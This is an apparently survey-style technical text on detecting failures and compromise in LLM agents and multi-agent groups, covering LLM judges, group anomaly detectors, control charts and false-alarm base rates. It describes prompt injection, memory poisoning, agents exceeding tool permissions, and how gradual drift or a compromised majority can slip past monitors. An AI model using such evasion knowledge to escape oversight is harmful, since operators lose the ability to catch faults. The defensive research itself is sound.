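The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes between detectors that work on signals extracted from a run and detectors that use a language model to interpret the run's full context. LLM judges are in the second group. They need no training data, and an operator can give them the agent's written specification to check the run against.

*Agent System Operations* (2026) lists three ways for a judge to find the faulty step in a failed run. It can read the whole log and name the step, read one step at a time and stop at the first error, or repeatedly split the log in two and keep the half it judges to contain the error. For a 64-step run, the first method takes one call to the judge, the second takes up to 64, and the third takes six. Reading step by step suits a live monitor because it doesn't require later steps, but it may miss mistakes that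 only look wrong in light of later events.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were much better at deciding whether a run had gone wrong than at finding where. The best detection F1 was 69.9% for software engineering, 80.0% for scientific work and 88.2% for computer use. Other tests used different runs, so the figures in the table below are not directly comparable. *CatchBench* (2026) gave judges 126 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. *FALAT* (2026) used failure logs from two sets of multi-agent systems, one generated by an algorithm and one built by hand.

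| Runs | Best general-purpose model | Faulty step named exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (*Locating Hidden Failures*) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| Computer use (*Locating Hidden Failures*) | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |
| Failed runs (*CatchBench*) | GPT-5.5 | 45.2% |
| Algorithm-generated systems (*FALAT*) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% |
| Hand-crafted systems (*FALAT*) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.9% |

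Even frontier models usually fail to name the exact step, but their answers are often close. On the software-engineering runs, GPT-5.5 named the right step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps of it 48.7% of the time. That may be good enough for a person reading the log. But if an agent automatically returns to the step before the supposed error, an answer three steps too late leaves the real error in place, while one three steps too early only makes the agent redo some work.

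These figures don't show that TrajAD's small model is better than a frontier judge. TrajAD scored 53.8% on faults inserted at known places, and it had been trained on the same kinds of faults. The frontier models had no such training, and many of the runs they judged were longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compared the longest quarter of runs in each dataset with the rest, and found that accuracy at locating the first error dropped more on the longer runs than accuracy on individual steps. This makes sense because finding the first error requires judging every earlier step correctly. A judge that is right about each step 95% of the time, independently, will clear 19 good steps and then catch an error at the twentieth in 36% of runs (0.95²⁰).

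*FALAT* adds structure to the search by tracing the dependencies between steps to find the source of an error. This raised exact localisation to 46.0% for the algorithm-generated systems and 29.1% for the hand-crafted ones.

Localisation scores need a simple baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first tool call. A program that always answered "the first call" would therefore score 68.1% without reading the runs.

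Detection scores have a similar weakness. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.852 even though it flagged every clean run. A related judge with 14 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.923, flagged none of the clean runs and caught 86% of the faulty ones. The difference in F1 is modest, but the smaller judge would be useless in practice. Publishing the share of runs that a detector flags would expose this problem. *OpenClawBench* (2026) reports this share when it compares a specially trained 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with GPT-5.4, which had no special training.

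Knowing the outcome can also sway a judge, which may excuse misbehaviour if it knows that the agent's code passed its tests. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged runs for nine kinds of misbehaviour, such as repeating a step or issuing commands that contradict the agent's stated analysis. The researchers withheld the result of runs that passed. For runs that failed, they told the judge which tests had failed, and as a check they had it judge twenty of these runs again without that information. The procedure is sensible, but the researchers did not label any runs by hand, so the paper gives no accuracy figure for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest judges.

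### Scoring a group of agents

When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can become another's input. *MAADBench* (2026) tested groups of agents on puzzles and found that errors in observing a clue often led to errors in solving it, calling tools and updating the shared state. A detector that examines one agent at a time would raise several alarms and miss the connection between them.

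Most detectors for groups therefore represent the group as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge connects two agents if one receives messages from the other. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also includes the tools as nodes. A language model checks the nodes (has an agent used a tool outside its permissions?), the edges (has a message changed the task without authority?) and whole paths through the graph. The paper's two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's Magentic-One system, give examples of what this method can catch but don't measure how often it makes mistakes.

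Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, built a detector that learns only from normal conversations. It has four steps:

1. **Describe each agent.** The detector converts an agent's response into an embedding. It joins this to a combined embedding of the agent's neighbours and the average embedding of the whole group, and a small network compresses the three into one vector *z*.
2. **Invent some bad agents.** During training, the detector adds random noise to some normal embeddings, in proportion to their size, and learns to place the noisy agents far from the normal ones.
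3. **Score each agent.** An agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to everyone in the group, with the sign reversed: s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ).
4. **Isolate the suspects.** The three agents with the highest scores lose their connections to the others.

Suppose three of eight agents are compromised. Two different agents have a similarity of 0.9 if both are normal or both are compromised, and 0.1 otherwise. Each agent has a similarity of 1 with itself. A normal agent scores −(1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/8 = −0.61. A compromised agent scores −(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/8 = −0.41, which is higher, so the detector isolates the three compromised agents.

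Across four arrangements of agents and six sets of attacks, BlindGuard's AUROC was between 59.6% and 93.8%. G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled attacks, scored higher, between 93.8% and 100%. Labels helped much less against a new kind of attack. When G-Safeguard was trained on prompt injection and tested on attacks on the agents' memories, its AUROC dropped to between 59.6% and 64.0%, while BlindGuard's was between 73.3% and 78.7%.

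The tests always had exactly three compromised agents, and the detector always isolated three. In a real group, nobody would know how many agents were compromised. A detector that followed this rule in a group of eight uncompromised agents would still isolate three of them.

XG-Guard, the detector presented in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compares each agent with the average of the current conversation. It compares both whole responses and individual tokens, since a malicious request may occupy only a few words of an otherwise normal message. Using the current conversation as the reference means that a group discussing medicine isn't treated as anomalous just because earlier groups discussed mathematics.

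The token scores also help to explain an alarm. In one example, they highlighted the phrase "find the personal details", although they sometimes highlight punctuation too. XG-Guard's AUROC was between 87.1% and 99.6% in its own tests. (The paper's text claims more than 90% in every setting, but its results include 87.1% and 89.8%.)

Combining the two scores takes some care because a few extreme tokens can drag the token average towards the attack. The normal agents then look like the unusual ones. When Pan and colleagues simply averaged the two scores, the AUROC against tool attacks in one arrangement fell from 99.6% to 48.3%. Their solution is

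score = S + Cov(S, T) × T

where *S* is the response-level score, *T* is the token-level score, both are standardised, and Cov is their covariance. If the two scores rank the agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and reverses the token scores.

### Checking messages before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before the recipient acts on it, whereas BlindGuard and XG-Guard examine what agents have already said. A graph network simulates how the message would spread through the group. Another network, trained on clean conversations, reconstructs the resulting state of each agent and of the whole group. If any reconstruction error is too large, the system blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it, without having to isolate any agent.

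Their motivation was a pilot study with six agents. After an attack on one of them, no agent's state differed from normal by more than 3%, but the state of the group differed by 51.8%. The measure may overstate the effect. If the group's state is a sum in which the agents' states partly cancel, small changes will look large. For example, states of 100 and −90 add up to 10. If each changes by 3%, to 103 and −87.3, the sum rises 57%, to 15.7.

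Shi and colleagues compared the defences on groups of eight agents with three attacks, averaging over four kinds of attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

About four-fifths of SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard comes from memory poisoning, where attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time with SAIGuard and 39.0% with XG-Guard. The two were nearly equal on prompt injection (8.5% and 9.1%). The memory poisoning result conflicts with XG-Guard's own tests. Pan and colleagues used the same source of poisoned memories and found that XG-Guard cut attack success from an average of 22.3% to 4.3%, whereas in the SAIGuard tests it cut attack success only from 51.2% to 39.0%. The set-ups must have differed in some important way, and an independent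 comparison would be more convincing than either set of tests.

The simulation also seems to contribute less than its prominence suggests. On the memory attacks, SAIGuard identified harmful messages with an F1 of 98.7%, and removing the simulation lowered this only to 96.0%. Most of the benefit may come from checking messages before delivery.

### When most of the group misbehaves

BlindGuard and XG-Guard both use the group as their standard of normal behaviour, and Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that most agents are benign. The table shows what happens when this assumption is false, using BlindGuard's scoring rule on eight agents with the same similarities as before.

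| Group | Score of normal agents | Score of compromised agents | Which agents look anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 normal, 3 compromised in the same way | −0.61 | −0.41 | The compromised ones |
| 3 normal, 5 compromised in the same way | −0.41 | −0.61 | The normal ones |
| 3 normal, 5 compromised in different ways | −0.41 | −0.21 | The compromised ones |

In the second case, the defence would isolate all three normal agents and leave the compromised ones in charge, which is worse than having no defence. The defence works in the third case because the compromised agents differ from each other as much as they differ from the normal ones. The outcome therefore depends on both how many agents misbehave and how similarly they do so. Compromised agents would often behave alike. Agents that run on the same model may fall for the same planted instruction, and roughly 700 agents worked together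 in the Hugging Face breach. An honest mistake can have the same effect. If one agent misreads a clue and six others build on it, the one that notices the error will look like the outlier.

XG-Guard's covariance correction wouldn't help here, because it works when the response scores and token scores disagree. If a majority has shifted both averages, the two scores agree and are both wrong.

SAIGuard is less vulnerable to a misbehaving majority because its reference is a set of clean past conversations, which the majority can't change. But none of these tests included a compromised majority. A fixed reference also brings back the problem XG-Guard was meant to solve, which is that a legitimate conversation on a new topic may look anomalous.

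An operator could use the group's average to find agents that disagree and a reference outside the group to decide who is right. The gap between the two sides is 0.2 in both of the first two cases in the table, so a detector can tell that the group has split even when it can't tell which side is at fault. It could then pause the group and have a person, or a judge with the written specification, compare the two positions. If all eight agents misbehave in the same way, there is no split to find, and only the outside reference can reveal the problem.

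## Watching metrics for sudden and gradual change

A fault can change every run slightly without making any one of them look wrong. If an agent that used to make 12 tool calls per task starts making 15, a judge that reads one of the new runs may find nothing odd. To detect the change, an operator has to compare many runs, using a metric recorded over time and a rule for deciding when the metric has moved too far.

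### Fixed limits and three-sigma charts

The simplest rule is a fixed limit chosen in advance, such as the clinic agent's limit of 15 calls. Suppose another agent's specification allows 30 calls per task, and the agent averages 12, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings scatter around the mean) of 3. A runaway loop will soon pass 30. But if the mean rises to 15, the limit is still five standard deviations away, and only about one task in 3.5 million would exceed it.

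A control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories, takes its limits from the baseline instead. The usual version is the three-sigma chart, which raises an alarm if a reading falls outside

μ ± 3σ

where μ is the baseline mean and σ is the standard deviation. The limits here are 3 and 21 calls. If the readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 0.27% of them will fall outside the limits by chance, or one in 370. After the mean rises to 15, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away, so about 2.3% of tasks exceed it and the first alarm takes 44 tasks on average. The wait can be much longer, since about one time in ten there will be no alarm in the first 100 tasks.

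The chart is slow because it tests each reading separately. Ten tasks in a row with 17 calls each would be extremely unusual for this agent, but none would raise an alarm because 17 is below the limit of 21.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations from the mean. It converts each reading to standard deviations, y = (x − μ)/σ, and keeps two running sums:

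C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − yₜ − k)

The first sum detects increases and the second detects decreases. Either one raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* at every step keeps ordinary variation from building up. The allowance is usually half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect, so it is 0.5 standard deviations for a shift of one standard deviation. A common choice for *h* is 5 standard deviations. To detect an increase for this agent, the operator subtracts 13.5 from each reading, adds up the results without letting the sum fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes 15 calls.

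The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives more weight to recent readings. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Roberts introduced it in 1959. Starting from the baseline mean, it computes

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

If λ is 0.2, the latest task has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. After the first few readings, the limits settle at

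μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

With *L* set to 2.938, the control limits are 9.06 and 14.94 calls. The table shows both charts over ten invented tasks after the mean has risen to about 15.

| Task | Calls | CUSUM for increases, in calls (limit 15) | EWMA (limit 14.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.5 | 12.40 |
| 2 | 17 | 4.0 | 13.32 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.5 | 13.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.0 | 13.64 |
| 5 | 18 | 9.5 | 14.52 |
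| 6 | 13 | 9.0 | 14.21 |
| 7 | 15 | 10.5 | 14.37 |
| 8 | 14 | 11.0 | 14.30 |
| 9 | 17 | 14.5 | 14.84 |
| 10 | 16 | 17.0 | 15.07 |

Every reading is well inside the three-sigma limits, but both charts raise an alarm at the tenth task. The CUSUM also estimates the new mean as 13.5 + 17/10 = 15.2 calls, where 10 is the number of tasks since the sum was last zero. That count suggests roughly when the change began, so the operator knows which day's updates to look at first.

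The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm for each chart. In the first row, nothing has changed, so every alarm is false and a higher number is better.

| New mean (shift) | Three-sigma | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (none) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 13.5 (0.5σ) | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 15 (1σ) | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 18 (2σ) | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
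| 21 (3σ) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects the rise to 15 calls in about 10 tasks, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart, and raises fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart detects a jump to 21 slightly faster, so operators often run both.

After repairing an agent, an operator may want a more sensitive chart in case the repair failed. Starting the chart's two cumulative sums at half the limit instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

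An agent's behaviour can also become more erratic while its mean stays the same, for instance if it finishes half its tasks sooner and gets stuck on the other half. The textbook recommends a second chart for this, which tracks

v = (√|y| − 0.822)/0.349

This number tends to rise when readings scatter more widely in either direction. If the standard deviation grows by 50%, a CUSUM of *v* takes about 19 readings to raise an alarm, compared with 103 for a chart that tests each value of *v* separately with the same false-alarm rate.

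### Where the textbook figures stop applying

These averages assume that the readings are normally distributed and independent, and that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, the documentation for a statistics package, points out that users are unlikely to know the true values. Its calculations also assume that the shift is present from the first reading. Each of these assumptions can fail for agents.

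Calls per task often don't follow a normal distribution, because a few tasks take much longer than the rest. In the earlier example, 90% of the research agent's tasks are lookups averaging 5 calls and 10% are surveys averaging 40. If the standard deviations within the two types are 1 and 4, the overall standard deviation is 10.6 and the upper three-sigma limit is 40.4. Almost half the surveys exceed that limit, so about one task in 22 raises a false alarm, instead of the one in 370 expected with a normal distribution. Using a separate baseline for each task type solves this problem, as it does for a changing task mix.

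Small counts, such as errors per hour, are skewed too. In the textbook's example, a fault in wire connections occurs 1.88 times per sample on average, and a three-sigma chart gives a false alarm every 79 samples. A CUSUM designed for counts gives one every 109 samples and detects a rise to 3.2 faults per sample slightly sooner.

Readings from any system that interacts with its users are unlikely to be independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should treat a deployed model's interactions as one dependent sequence, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. An agent might also get a batch of similar tasks, so one long run tends to follow another. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5 that fades with distance, the total over a long stretch varies 1.7 times as widely as it would if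 the readings were independent. A CUSUM or EWMA set up for independent readings would then raise too many false alarms.

Xie suggests looking for a change in how each reading depends on the earlier ones. One way is to predict the next reading from the last and chart the prediction errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings, the prediction after a 16-call task is 14 calls, halfway back to the mean. But the predictions also partly follow a real change, so a lasting rise of 3 calls leaves an average error of only 1.5, or 0.58 standard deviations of the errors. The CUSUM then takes nearly 30 tasks to detect the rise, up from about 10.

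Xie also gives a general form for all these charts, in which the alarm time is

τ = the first *t* at which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

Here the *Z*s are the readings so far, *W* is any statistic computed from them, and *b* is the threshold. The readings could be human corrections, refusals or the error rate for one group of users. The aim of sequential change detection is to choose *W* and *b* so that false alarms are rare and real changes are found quickly. Repeating an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms. If a fresh test each day has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. Xie's paper is a discussion piece and doesn't test any of this on a deployed model.

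The baseline is also an estimate. In the textbook's simulation of a standard way of estimating σ from 25 small samples, about a tenth of the estimates were less than 90% of the true value. If the operator estimates σ as 2.7 instead of 3, the three-sigma chart gives a false alarm every 144 tasks on average instead of every 370. Wider limits compensate for this. In a textbook example with 100 baseline readings, *L* is raised from 2.938 to 3.384 to be 90% sure that the average gap between false alarms is at least 465 readings.

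Even with a perfect baseline, an agent that does 5,000 tasks a day will trigger about 13 false alarms a day if the rate is one per 370 tasks. Monitoring many metrics at once adds more.

### Matching by shape

Control charts flag readings that are too high or too low, but the order of the readings can also be abnormal. Suppose the research agent works in bursts, so that its calls per minute climb to 8 and then fall back. A runaway loop might climb to 8 and stay there, which is abnormal even though no single reading is higher than in a normal burst.

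One way to detect this is to store windows of normal readings and compare each new window with all of them. The anomaly score is the distance to the most similar stored window, its nearest neighbour. A simple distance is the sum of the differences, minute by minute. Say that the operator has stored two normal windows of six minutes:

- A complete burst: 2, 6, 8, 5, 2, 1
- The start of a burst: 1, 1, 2, 2, 6, 8

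A runaway loop with the readings 2, 6, 8, 8, 8, 8 is at a distance of 16 from the complete burst (0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 6 + 7) and 20 from the other window, so its score is 16. A normal burst that starts a minute later (2, 2, 6, 8, 5, 2) has a score of 13, which is almost as high, because its readings don't line up with those of the complete burst even though the shape is nearly identical.

Dynamic time warping corrects for this by letting one reading match several neighbouring readings in the other window. It finds the cheapest way to match two windows *x* and *y* in order, using the rule

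D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)}

where D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first *i* readings of one with the first *j* of the other.

| New window | Minute by minute | Unlimited warping | Warping by at most one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal burst, one minute late | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Runaway loop | 16 | 2 | 14 |

Unlimited warping correctly makes the late burst look normal, but it also makes the loop look normal. The stored start of a burst ends with a single reading of 8, and warping can stretch that reading to cover the loop's last four minutes. If warping can only match readings at most a minute apart, the loop's score returns to 14 and the late burst's stays at 1.

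To set the threshold, the operator can compare each stored window with its nearest neighbour among the others. This comparison should exclude windows that overlap in time, because they are nearly identical and would make the threshold too low.

Shape matching can't detect this loop in its first three minutes, when it looks identical to a normal burst. It also can't distinguish a loop from a long, legitimate job, such as downloading 300 files, which would keep an agent at 8 calls a minute for more than half an hour. Checking whether the agent is repeating the same call and getting the same result would usually show whether it is in a loop.

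### Fixed and adaptive baselines

An agent's normal behaviour changes as it accumulates memories or its users bring new work. A fixed baseline always compares new readings with the same early period, while an adaptive baseline compares them with a moving window of recent readings.

A fixed baseline detects gradual change much better than a moving one. Suppose the mean starts at 12 calls per task and rises by 0.01 with every task, reaching 22 after 1,000 tasks. With a fixed baseline, the upper three-sigma limit stays at 21, and by then nearly two-thirds of tasks exceed it. With a baseline of the last 200 tasks, the baseline average lags about 100 tasks behind, so the current mean is never more than about 1 call above it. Roughly one task in 280 then raises an alarm, which is hard to distinguish from the usual one in 370 when the mean is steady.

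The fixed baseline produces hundreds of false alarms if the extra calls are part of a better way of working, but if they are a fault, the adaptive baseline hides it.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this trade-off for groups of agents that learn from each other. Their method reduces the behaviour of a whole group to one number at each point in time:

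1. Ask every agent the same questions and convert the answers to embeddings.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of agents, including the same agent at different times, and place them all on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible.
3. Measure how far the group's positions at each time differ from its positions at every other time, and use those distances to give each time a single coordinate.
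4. Plot this coordinate on a control chart with a fixed or an adaptive baseline.

The method computes the map from all the data, including later readings. A live monitor would have to fix the map in advance using data from a reference period, and any misbehaviour by the agent during that period would distort it.

In the main simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o mini answered 50 questions, 10 of which had correct answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with some of the answers and had to learn the rest from the other agents. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, so learning was necessary. But learning also moved the group away from its early behaviour, so the chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms. With an adaptive baseline of 200 steps, the readings mostly stayed within the limits.

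Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving a planted phrase instead of real answers. The adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row when the agent changed abruptly. When the agent changed gradually, the chart's limits moved with the readings, so it rarely raised an alarm while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined and did not recover.

A simple program that looks up stored answers replaced the language models so that the test could be repeated hundreds of times. Slower changes consistently caused fewer alarms. In one simulation of 100,000 agents, 100 misbehaving agents spread the phrase to 57% of the others without increasing the alarm rate. The adaptive chart did better in larger groups with only 50 questions, where the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times its normal level. This increase is measurable over thousands of readings, but an operator watching one group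 might not notice it.

### What is proved about the trade-off

The first proof concerns a sudden, lasting shift. Suppose the mean rises by 3 calls and the adaptive baseline covers the last 200 tasks. After 50 tasks, a quarter of the baseline comes from after the change, so the gap between the new mean and the baseline has shrunk to 2.25 calls. After 200 tasks, all of the baseline comes from after the change, and the gap is zero. From then on, the alarm rate is the same as before the change, so an operator who missed the early alarms would get no further warning of the shift. The same reasoning applies to any metric, including those of a single agent.

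Helm and colleagues also prove that harmful change can be gradual enough to keep the alarm rate as close to normal as desired. The total change can be of any size up to a certain maximum, provided enough agents take part. For fixed baselines, they prove that a legitimate shift larger than the chart's limits makes false alarms nearly certain. (Their theorem also states that a fixed baseline detects harmful drift, but the proof covers only the failures.)

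The proofs assume that normal readings are independent and come from the same distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true in practice or in their own simulations, but they expect the results to extend to some dependent readings. The result on gradual change also relies on assumptions about how strongly misbehaviour affects the chart, and they do not derive these assumptions from real agents.

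A CUSUM helps but does not fully solve the problem. In the example where the mean rises by 0.01 calls per task, a CUSUM with the same adaptive baseline would raise an alarm roughly every 90 tasks instead of every 465. If the rise were ten times slower, the gap between the mean and the baseline would be only 0.1 calls, and the alarm rate would be almost normal. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would detect the slower rise, but it would also raise alarms on legitimate drift.

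Helm and colleagues go further and conjecture, without proof, that no monitor of any kind can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. The conjecture is easy to believe for a monitor that has only the readings, because a harmful change and a legitimate one could produce the same numbers.

But operators often have other information. In the simulation, a monitor with a list of correct answers would have found the planted phrase immediately. A company might know that a rise in tool calls began when it added a new database. It's unclear whether the conjecture covers monitors with this kind of information, because it depends on "appropriate regularity conditions" that Helm and colleagues do not specify. Helm and colleagues expect monitors that can read tool calls or reasoning to face the same trade-off, but call this an open question.

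An operator can run an adaptive chart and a fixed chart together. An alarm from the adaptive chart suggests a sudden change. If only the fixed chart raises an alarm, the change was probably gradual, and somebody should compare the agent's current behaviour with its specification before approving a new baseline.

### The Agent Stability Index

Some researchers combine many metrics into one score. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index with 12 measures in four categories.

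| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | How often the agents use each tool; the order of calls; the values of arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Share of decisions with broad agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; how closely agents keep to their roles |
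| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of errors; how often people have to intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each category, then takes a weighted sum of the averages. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

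Combining the measures can hide a serious problem in one of them, just as averaging the steps of a run can. Human intervention counts for a third of the last category, or 6.7% of the index. If that measure fell to 0 and everything else were perfect, the index would still be 0.93. It would be 0.80 if all three boundary measures fell to 0, and exactly 0.75 if every tool-use measure did, which is still not below the threshold. An operator would do better to chart the measures separately.

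The baseline is also very short. A tool that the agents use in 3% of interactions has a 54% chance of not appearing in the first 20. Those interactions may be unrepresentative, because agents that gather data first and write a report later change their tool use in every normal workflow.

The alarm rule depends on how far each window moves, which Rath doesn't specify. If the windows don't overlap, an alarm takes at least 150 interactions, but the median workflow in the study had 127. If each window moves by one interaction, the second and third windows contain almost the same data as the first, so requiring three windows in a row offers little protection against false alarms.

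Rath applied the index to 847 simulated workflows, with behaviour modelled on GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often real agents drift. The paper's list of limitations could mislead readers into thinking the data came from real agents, because it describes the data as coming from financial services and mentions observation periods of up to 18 months.

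### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a single metric that needs no judge and no embeddings. Bi-predictability measures how much of the information in an interaction is shared between what comes before an outcome and the outcome itself:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

*S* is the situation, *A* is the action and *S′* is what happens next. *H* is entropy, the uncertainty in each, measured in bits. MI is mutual information, or how much knowing *S* and *A* reduces the uncertainty about *S′*. Suppose the situation and the action are two independent coin tosses, and the outcome always copies the action. Each of the three has 1 bit of entropy, for a total of 3, and the mutual information is 1 bit, so *P* is 0.33. If the outcome had nothing to do with either toss, *P* would be 0. The maximum is 0.5. A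 rise or fall from the baseline may indicate a problem.

Hafez and colleagues tested the metric on conversations between a "student" (the small model Llama 3.1 8B) and three "teachers" (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini). They treated the conversation so far as the situation, the student's reply as the action, and the teacher's next message as the outcome. After 30 normal turns, they inserted contradictions, changes of topic or irrelevant remarks. Bi-predictability and a related measure, both computed only from how often each token occurred, detected the disruption in all 9 trials in each condition.

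Detection succeeded in all nine cases, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 66% to 100%. All the tests used the same student model, and none of the conversations involved an agent using tools to work through a task. The disruptions were also abrupt, and one kind was a change of topic, which users of real agents often make for good reasons.

The metric seems to track the form of a conversation more than its quality. It correlated significantly with the similarity of the texts in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with a language model's ratings of their quality in only 15. The metric might therefore not change if an agent gave wrong answers in its usual vocabulary.

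The evidence is more extensive for programs trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated running robot. Across 168 trials with disturbances such as altered gravity or noisy sensors, bi-predictability and three related measures together detected 89.3%, compared with 44.0% for monitoring the reward. Their median delay was 42 windows, compared with 184 for the reward. But Hafez and colleagues excluded programs from the detection rates if their readings were unstable before the disturbance, because setting a threshold requires a steady baseline. A steady baseline is much easier to get from a robot that runs in a straight line than from an agent whose tasks change every day.

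## Setting the threshold when real anomalies are rare

The right threshold for a detector depends on how rare real anomalies are. In many of the benchmarks described so far, about half the runs are abnormal. In a deployed system, the share might be one in 10,000. At that rate, a detector with excellent benchmark results can raise hundreds of false alarms for every real anomaly it catches.

### The base-rate calculation

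Suppose an agent completes *N* runs and a share π of them should raise an alarm. This share is the base rate. If the detector has recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*, then

- πN runs are anomalous, and the detector correctly flags πRN of them;
- (1 − π)N runs are acceptable, and the detector wrongly flags (1 − π)FN of them.

In the formula for precision, *N* cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

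The ratio of correct to false alarms is simpler:

correct / false = π/(1 − π) × R/F

In Advani's main test, which had 836 bad runs and 1,000 good ones, Trajectory Guard had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91. These figures imply 836 × 0.91 × 0.06/0.94 = 48.6 false alarms on the good runs, a rate of 4.86%. The table applies this recall and false alarm rate to an operator with 100,000 runs a day.

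| Base rate | Anomalies | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,100 | 4,370 | 68% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 910 | 4,810 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 91 | 4,860 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.1 | 4,860 | 0.19% |

With 10 real anomalies a day, only about 1 alarm in 535 is correct, and the F1 score falls from 0.92 on the benchmark to 0.004.

Better recall would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 10 anomalies, only 1 alarm in 487 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, more than 500 times lower than it is now.

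Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct. His number of intrusions and the 10 anomalies a day used here are both assumptions, so an operator should repeat the calculation with several base rates.

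Low precision also changes how people respond to alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. They suggested that most people would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. He also repeated old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

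An operator learns very little from the absence of an alarm. In the last row of the table, 99.99% of all runs are acceptable, and the figure rises only to 99.999% among runs without an alarm.

### Evidence from recent detectors

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, between 16% and 86% of runs were bad, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then tested several detectors, including a simple statistical model that used tool counts and features such as run length. Its AUROC was fairly high, at 87.9%, but if 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one.

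The false-alarm rate also depends on which acceptable runs the test includes. The same model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", the harmless runs that are hardest to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Trajectory Guard's results similarly imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.8% on runs recorded as structured tool calls and 9.5% on runs recorded as plain-language steps. For every 100,000 acceptable runs a day, those rates would produce about 3,800 and 9,500 false alarms respectively.

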